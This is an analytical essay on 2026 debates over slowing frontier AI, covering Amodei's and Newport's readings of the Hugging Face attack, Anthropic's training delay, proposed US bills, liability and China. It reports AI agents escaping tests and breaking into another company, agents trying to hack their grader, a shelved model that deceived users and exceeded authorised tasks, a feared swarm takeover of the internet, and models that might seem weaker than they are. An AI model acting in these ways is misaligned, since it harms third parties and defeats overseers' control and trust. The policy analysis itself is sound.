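Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for its competitors. According to Trent, Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours. ABC News, in the full headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), called agreeing the easy part. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up.

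Anthropic did not visibly slow down that autumn. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubled pace with Amodei's appeal. That comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of the period METR measured came before the appeal. Claude Fable 5.2 is a better example, because Anthropic released it on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, and it scored above the existing trend.

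### Two readings of the same attack

Amodei and Newport both thought the Hugging Face attack showed that someone should restrain the companies, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

| | Amodei | Newport |
|---|---|---|
| Why it happened | Misaligned agents worked together as a swarm, and any frontier company could have a similar incident | OpenAI added dangerous features to ordinary agents, removed restrictions and fenced them in badly |
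| What to fear next | A more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage | More break-ins, well short of catastrophe |
| What to do | Slow the improvement of models so that safety work can keep up | Make the companies follow normal research safety rules and build useful products |

In Amodei's account, the agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. He reasons that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

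That puts the danger between March and September 2027. Amodei's forecast about code was less than a year late. Another check is the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks 2.4 times as long after six months and nearly six times as long after twelve. This makes much more damaging attacks plausible, but nobody has shown that it would be enough to take over the internet.

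Newport compares OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway, hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. On this view, the crash reflects more on the people who ran the contest than on the future of cars. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are.

The known facts fit both accounts. The incidents at Anthropic support Amodei's claim that OpenAI was not uniquely careless, but they also fit Newport's view that all the companies are careless. If companies isolate their tests properly and the break-ins stop, even with more capable models, Newport will look right. If agents keep getting out of well-run tests, the agents are the problem, and Amodei's reading is better.

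### Does Newport's argument need an unreachable goal?

Newport's case for intervention runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence. Nobody knows how to, and it may not be possible.
2. Many people at these companies nevertheless believe that humanity's fate depends on who wins the race to build it.
3. People who believe this care less about the damage they do on the way.
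4. They therefore run reckless experiments, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.
5. The harm is avoidable, but the companies are too committed to superintelligence to reform themselves.
6. So outsiders should intervene.

The conclusion does not depend on the first step, that the companies cannot build superintelligence. Even if they can, the people in steps 2 and 3 would still believe in the race and neglect the damage. The attack would still have happened, and Hugging Face would still have had a right not to be attacked.

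American law on negligence treats the question in a similar way. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand wrote that it is negligent to omit a precaution when

B < P × L,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that better isolation would have cost OpenAI $2 million, that its agents had a 10% chance of escaping, and that an escape would do $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so leaving out the isolation would be negligent. Nobody needs to know whether superintelligence is possible to make this calculation. If it is possible, *L* only gets larger.

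Newport's first step matters more for the choice of remedy. Good safety rules are enough if the goal is out of reach, because a careful company then can't accidentally build something that nobody can control. But a company that can reach the goal could follow every rule for running tests and still build a dangerous system. Someone who rejects the first step should therefore want at least as much intervention as Newport does, and probably more.

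The first step also supports intervention by suggesting that a country loses nothing by leaving a race nobody can win. This helps Newport deny that he would be handing China the lead. He adds that AI is much more than language models, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall progress in general. That was easier to argue when he wrote it on 10 September than at the end of the year, because language models produced the major mathematical results of that autumn, and a slowdown might have delayed some of them.

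Step 5 is the weakest. Both companies paused some training after the summer's incidents, so they can change their behaviour at least for a while. Newport also relies on a judgment about motives. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have wanted a good score to impress investors, but his sources have persuaded him that ideology matters more. If ordinary competition was the main cause, companies with no interest in superintelligence would cut the same corners, and regulators should look at incentives before beliefs.

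### Why a company would ask others to slow it down

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies are free to slow themselves down. That is true, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off slowing down together.

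Whether the name fits depends on how much the companies care about catastrophe. In a simple example, two companies each earn 50 points of profit if both race or both slow down. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if only one does and 20% if both race. Each company's score is its profit minus a penalty for risk. The penalty is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the number of points the company would give up to avoid a catastrophe that was otherwise certain.

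| What happens | Score if catastrophe counts as 100 points | Score if catastrophe counts as 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 45 | 25 |
| The company races and its rival slows down | 65 | 5 |
| The company slows down and its rival races | 5 | −55 |
| Both race | 30 | −50 |

At 100 points, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The company prefers to race even when its rival has slowed down (65 against 45), so only a penalty will hold it back. At 500 points, it still won't slow down alone, but it prefers to slow down if it knows its rival is doing the same (25 against 5), so it needs only proof that the others are keeping the agreement.

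In 2026, the companies mainly asked for ways to verify a slowdown. We would expect this if they greatly feared catastrophe, but a company that wanted to look responsible without risking a fine would ask for the same thing. Sacks's answer does not help in either column, because a company that slows down alone gets the lowest score in both. Competition law also restricts agreements between companies on a pace. Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

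A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with different numbers. The commenter argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes the world less safe. But every company can make this argument. If OpenAI believes the same about itself, both will race, and at least one of them will be wrong about being the safer leader.

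### The charge of a sales pitch

Trent thinks that existential risk is both Anthropic's marketing and its product. He points out that Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, a company report on the misuse of Claude and Amodei's essay all came within days of each other. He says the word "frontier" works as a moat, a barrier that protects an established company from new competitors. The fact that an executive profits from a warning doesn't show that the warning is false, but it can be a good reason not to let that executive write the rules.

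Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, makes that second argument. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but thinks the plan suits Anthropic. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. Amodei's own essay gives Karpf some support. In it, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so Anthropic gives up very little by calling for a slowdown on those terms.

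Karpf is also right about a weakness in the first step of the plan. Amodei compares the outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but METR has no such power. That autumn, it could disclose Anthropic's redactions but not prevent them.

Among other critics, the journalist Reed Albergotti connected the calls to the companies' business models, and the science writer Philip Ball treated the talk of superintelligence as a story the industry tells about itself. According to Thompson, rapid improvement in models creates "overhangs", abilities that companies and customers cannot yet fully use, and a slower pace would benefit the frontier companies' business by giving them time to catch up.

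These explanations may well account for the tone of the warnings and the remedies the companies prefer, but not for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, and OpenAI's disclosure embarrassed the company and exposed it to legal trouble. Warnings that AI is dangerous may help to sell it, but few customers want a product that breaks into other companies during testing.

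### What the delay costs Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if necessary.

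Press reports differ on what Anthropic has paused. Fortune's headline refers to a pause on the next model's release, but the article describes a delay in training. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in general releases. Models already on sale will stay on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

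The calls and actions of 2026 differ a great deal in what they require a company to give up:

| Action | What the company gives up | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the July petition | Nothing | Everything |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Some secrecy | Training and releases |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Research into better methods, and sales |
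| Moving staff to safety work | Over 100 employees' work on making models more capable | The rest of that work |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | Every other use of the model |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A finished model | Work on the next one |

The staff moves may be Anthropic's largest sacrifice so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic can easily afford their salaries, but people who know how to train frontier models are scarce, and a rival would pay heavily to hire them.

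Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would cut a three-month lead roughly in half.

All this assumes that Anthropic would have begun pretraining in November. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay could be "safety-washing". The company may have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the new evaluators could. They would need to see when Anthropic had originally planned to start, which chips it had set aside and how it used them in the meantime. Lying would also be risky, since employees could expose it and US securities law forbids a listed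 company from knowingly misleading investors.

Anthropic already had its $81 billion when Amodei announced the delay. Announcing it before the sale would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity, because it could have cost the company money. If investors had paid 5% less for the shares, Anthropic would have raised about $4 billion less.

### What the share price can't show

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, shortly after the announcement. They closed up 15.86%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A sceptic could conclude that the delay was good advertising and cost the company nothing.

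But the shares had risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before anyone had read the essay, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports. The shares were new and volatile. They had initially sold for $83 and briefly fallen to $73.85 before recovering. If daily changes in a share price have a standard deviation of 6%, the price will rise by 7% or more on about one day in eight without any special news.

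There was also other news. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, links the rise to rumours of strong November sales. It cites an analyst who expected annualised revenue to grow about 10% that month, from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) mentions an expected cybersecurity announcement and several favourable analyst reports. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The whole market rose that day too, with the Nasdaq up 1.45%.

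The size of the increase also makes a single cause unlikely. Anthropic's market value rose by about $190 billion that day, more than twice what the company had raised in its share sale, and hardly anyone can think a six-week delay in training a model is worth that much.

Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, offered more useful evidence than the price. He told clients that he did not expect the delay to have a material effect on revenue unless Anthropic extended it, according to MarketWatch. If he is right, Anthropic gives up some of its technical lead but loses little money in the short run. The delay would then be modest evidence of sincerity, and a longer one would be better evidence.

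### The model OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI had already paid to train this model, and publicly admitting that the model had failed its safety tests is bad advertising. The decision to hold it back counts against the idea that the companies only talk about safety. But OpenAI might have made the same decision to protect its sales, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised.

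Shelving the model stopped development only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers' wait for a new model was about as long as the delay Anthropic plans for its next training run. OpenAI says that stricter requirements are now slowing its releases. Both companies have shown that they will accept delays of weeks for safety, at least when their position allows it. Neither has yet accepted a delay long enough to put it clearly behind its competitors.

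### "You need to stop the car!"

Many of the people who take the danger most seriously were unimpressed. On the day of the share listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

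According to Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's model implies that Anthropic's six-week training delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He adds that this is probably a slight underestimate.

A six-week delay can set research back by only a few days because Anthropic's researchers keep working and lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If the new model would make research 6% faster, they lose about 42 × 0.06 = 2.5 days of progress by going 42 days without it. If it would make research 50% faster, they lose 21 days. The training run that begins in January will also use whatever better methods the researchers have found by then.

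Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right about the six weeks. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while Lifland compares it with the time left until AI becomes dangerous. A delay can use up much of a company's lead and still do little for everyone else's safety.

Lifland thinks better of Anthropic's other experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as a rule for the whole industry. Lifland gives median estimates for both, assuming that companies apply the wait to each new model while AI takes over more and more of the research:

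| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland warns that the range around each is wide. The comparison between the measures is more reliable than the figures. Requiring a wait for every new model delays progress repeatedly, while postponing one training run delays it once.

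Häggström is harsher. After the September essay, he compared the companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h and replied, "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h, given the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, which he considers optimistic, waiting 14 days for each would total only 12 weeks.

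Others object to the strategy behind the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment. But he calls its safety standard "woefully inadequate", and thinks that by racing towards superintelligence, the company encourages others to do the same. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, and only then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have even less time for safety work at the most dangerous stage than it has taken now.

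Amodei still rejects a full stop or a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and kept racing, the project would want American companies to resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

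Karpf suspects Anthropic of serving its own interests, and Lifland suspects it of underestimating the danger, but they agree that Anthropic should not decide how fast it goes. Amodei partly agrees. In the essay that announced the delay, he asked Congress for a law that would let the government block the training of models, including Anthropic's.

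## Laws and bans proposed to stop or slow developers

By early December 2026, Congress had before it three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model. Some campaigners want a ban on superintelligence instead, and some industry critics would rather officials used existing laws. These proposals depend to very different degrees on the companies' claims about what AI can do. A ban on superintelligence prevents a catastrophe only if somebody can build superintelligence. A law that blocks models after a failed test works as long as the test is good. Suing a company whose AI agents broke into someone else's computers requires no view about the future of AI.

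### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It consists of a short preamble and one sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

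More than 800 people had signed by the time the institute published it. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

The 2023 pause would have ended after six months unless someone extended it. This prohibition would continue until someone showed that both conditions held, so the burden of proof would fall on developers. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how a government would enforce the ban.

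A ban on superintelligence could burden developers even if superintelligence is impossible, because the ban has to cover attempts to build it. Inspectors who waited for the finished system would arrive too late. Similarly, a law against building a perpetual-motion machine would not affect engineers, since nobody could break it, but a law against trying to build one could hinder them a lot, because inspectors might not be able to tell an attempt from ordinary work on better bearings.

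In practice, a ban would cover whatever inspectors can measure in advance, such as very large training runs. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover more of them, but probably also models that companies want for writing code or answering customers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible should therefore oppose a broad ban because it would be expensive, unless they share Newport's view that the experiments it would stop are reckless.

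### A ban on AI that builds AI

The protesters at Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026 wanted to ban recursive self-improvement. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Recursive self-improvement is an activity, so inspectors can look for it while companies are doing it. How much work a ban on it would stop depends on how the law defines it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three stages. People first design the experiments and write the code with AI's help, then AI does most of this work under supervision, and finally AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. He thinks the industry is in the middle stage. Banning all AI help would stop most current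 work at Anthropic, where Claude writes over 80% of the merged code, while banning only the last stage would stop almost nothing today because no company is known to have reached it.

It is hard to decide when supervision has become a formality. An engineer who had to approve 1,000 AI-made changes to a training system in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, too little time to have real control over them. A useful law would therefore have to specify how much review counts as supervision. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would let regulators do that.

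The case for banning the last stage, in which AI runs its own research, depends less on the companies being right than the case for banning superintelligence does. If AI is bad at running its own research, the ban only prevents some experiments that would have failed, but if AI is good at it, the ban applies at the point where people would otherwise lose control of the process. Narayanan gives a similar reason for wanting to regulate this stage.

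### How the bills in Congress developed

Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, negotiated the oldest of the three bills over months. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her to join. The part of the announcement about the model's ability to exploit flaws has since held up well.

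Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 23 July, the two introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a narrower proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

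Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking for the government to set binding standards and urging Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

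### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

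The figures come from California's AI laws, including SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and report on, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of both figures. Officials who wanted to block OpenAI's prototype after the attack would have had to show that something far worse was imminent.

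The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company later admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

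This episode is evidence that Anthropic's public warnings are not a reliable guide to what it asks for in private. A more charitable explanation is that the company wanted a bill that a Republican Congress might pass. But Amodei had already written in June that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed "to play a more substantial role", and the October draft gave them a rather small one.

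### The bills on the table in December

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lawmakers then released two stronger bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), both bills and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

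| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests the model | When the government can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | When the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent organisations | Unless the company has approval to release it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Nobody, as there is no binding federal standard | Independent organisations | When it is dangerous |
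| Anthropic's leaked draft | The text of the bill | Registered evaluators whom the company may pay | When it poses an imminent risk above the damage or injury figures |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current bills with a Republican sponsor, and the only one that directly addresses AI self-improvement. Its tests would apply before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. The regulator could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. The bill also provides for civil penalties.

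The sponsors of a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation rely more on what has happened than on what AI companies predict. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gives the executives' warnings more weight and wants Congress to heed them. But Schiff also wants independent monitors inside the companies, who could find out whether the warnings are true.

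The draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 14-fold in that time.

The bills may not become law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the Columbia professor Steven Cohen, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats. The administration does accept some oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they see the MONITOR Act as putting the administration's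 current practice into law.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after Politico published Anthropic's draft, Amodei proposed much stricter rules in the essay that announced the company's training delay. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
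2. The government, or testers it licenses, must test every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

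Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the fourth rule, while Anthropic has promised 14 days. He no longer wants federal law to override the states in most areas. The Democrats' victory may have changed what he thought Congress would pass, so the new principles aren't proof that the criticism in October changed his mind.

The third rule is easy to describe in law. The fourth and fifth require someone to measure capability, and there is no agreed way to do this. A commenter in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* likes the idea of a speed limit but admits to not knowing how to measure it.

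Suppose a law requires a wait whenever a model scores at least five points above the company's previous one on Epoch AI's index. A company could release six models, each four points better than the last, without ever having to wait. The total gain would be 24 points, the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait.

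A law limiting a developer's pace would require agreement on how to measure that pace. METR found that reasonable analyses of the same Anthropic data put the company's recent pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace. If the legal limit were 1.5 times, both sides in a legal dispute could cite a reasonable analysis that supported them.

A speed limit would change companies' incentive to exaggerate. They now benefit from high benchmark scores, which attract customers and investors. If a high score triggered a 90-day wait, a company would want to score just below the threshold. Hype might become less common, but evaluators would have to start looking for models that seem weaker than they are.

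### Who pays the evaluators

Much of this legislation relies on tests that do not exist yet. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods nobody had developed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) adds that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by assessors they choose.

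Even a good test depends on evaluators who are willing to report bad results. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who will pay the evaluators with desks at Anthropic, and how much. He says the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much to eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

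Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for the government, so the companies would not control their pay. But the evaluators would probably earn even less than METR's staff, and they could still leave to work for the companies. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have tested would help, though it would also make the job harder to fill.

### Liability and consumer protection

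The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company, that company could seek compensation.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, Amodei prefers the usual negligence standard and says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued. If OpenAI could show that it had isolated the agents reasonably by industry standards, the victim could not collect for negligence but could under a rule that ignores fault.

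Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks the commission could do much more with its existing powers. American law already forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, which include some hype. In 2024, under Khan, the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Because the case was about an untested claim, the FTC didn't need to know whether AI would ever replace lawyers.

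Liability measures are the easiest to accept for someone who distrusts every forecast, but they come too late for the worst cases, since nobody can sue if everyone dies. They also deter too little, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the end of November, takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $14 billion, because it would go bankrupt first. It therefore has a financial reason to take precautions against only about a seventh of the harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability has to supplement regulation.

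### When stopping is worth the cost

Someone who is unsure whether to believe the companies still has to decide what to support. Let *p* be the chance that the companies are right about what they will soon be able to build. Let *e* be the amount by which stopping them would reduce the chance of catastrophe if they are right, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

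p × e × L > C.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and stopping would cause a loss of 10, in the same units. If stopping would lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, then *e* is 0.2, and stopping is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. If other developers would carry on, stopping might lower the chance only from 30% to 28%. Then *e* is 0.02, and stopping is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%.

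So a person who doubts the companies may have more reason to stop them than a person who believes them:

| | Chance the companies are right | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the companies, but thinks a ban would work | 10% | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |
| Tends to believe the companies, but thinks a ban would fail | 40% | 0.02 | 8 | No |

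Most arguments about hype are about *p*. In this example, whether a ban would work makes just as much difference.

The sum leaves out several things, including that stopping would bring a greater loss if the companies are right, because powerful AI would also bring bigger benefits. Suppose the loss from stopping is 10 if they are wrong and 50 if they are right. With *e* at 0.2, the threshold for *p* rises only slightly, from 5% to 6.25%. With *e* at 0.02, stopping is never worthwhile, because even if the companies are right it would lose 50 and save only 20.

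The formula also ignores ordinary harms that a halt would prevent, such as further break-ins, which count in favour of stopping even if *p* is zero. It treats stopping as one decision, although a government can lift a pause after a year if the evidence changes, whereas extinction is permanent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make society less resilient, *e* could be negative. Nobody has reliable figures for *p* or *e*, so the formula is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding what to do.

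### China

If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, *e* may be close to zero. Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A long American halt would use up that lead. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days might not, because Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

China's main disadvantage is computing power. In November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That estimate compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the countries. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Better methods can close the gap. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls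 sixfold a year, a developer with a fourteenth of the computing power could match today's best models in about 18 months.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in these data centres. So the United States can slow its competitors while slowing itself, as Amodei proposes. He wants tighter controls on chips and remote access to them, better security for model weights, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

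The controls don't stop all smuggling, though. On 3 December Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. The controls also give China another reason to make its own chips, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek already uses Huawei's for a substantial share of its live traffic.

A verified agreement would be better than a lead that keeps shrinking. Inspectors could count chips and visit large data centres, but these checks become less useful as dangerous models need less computing power. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

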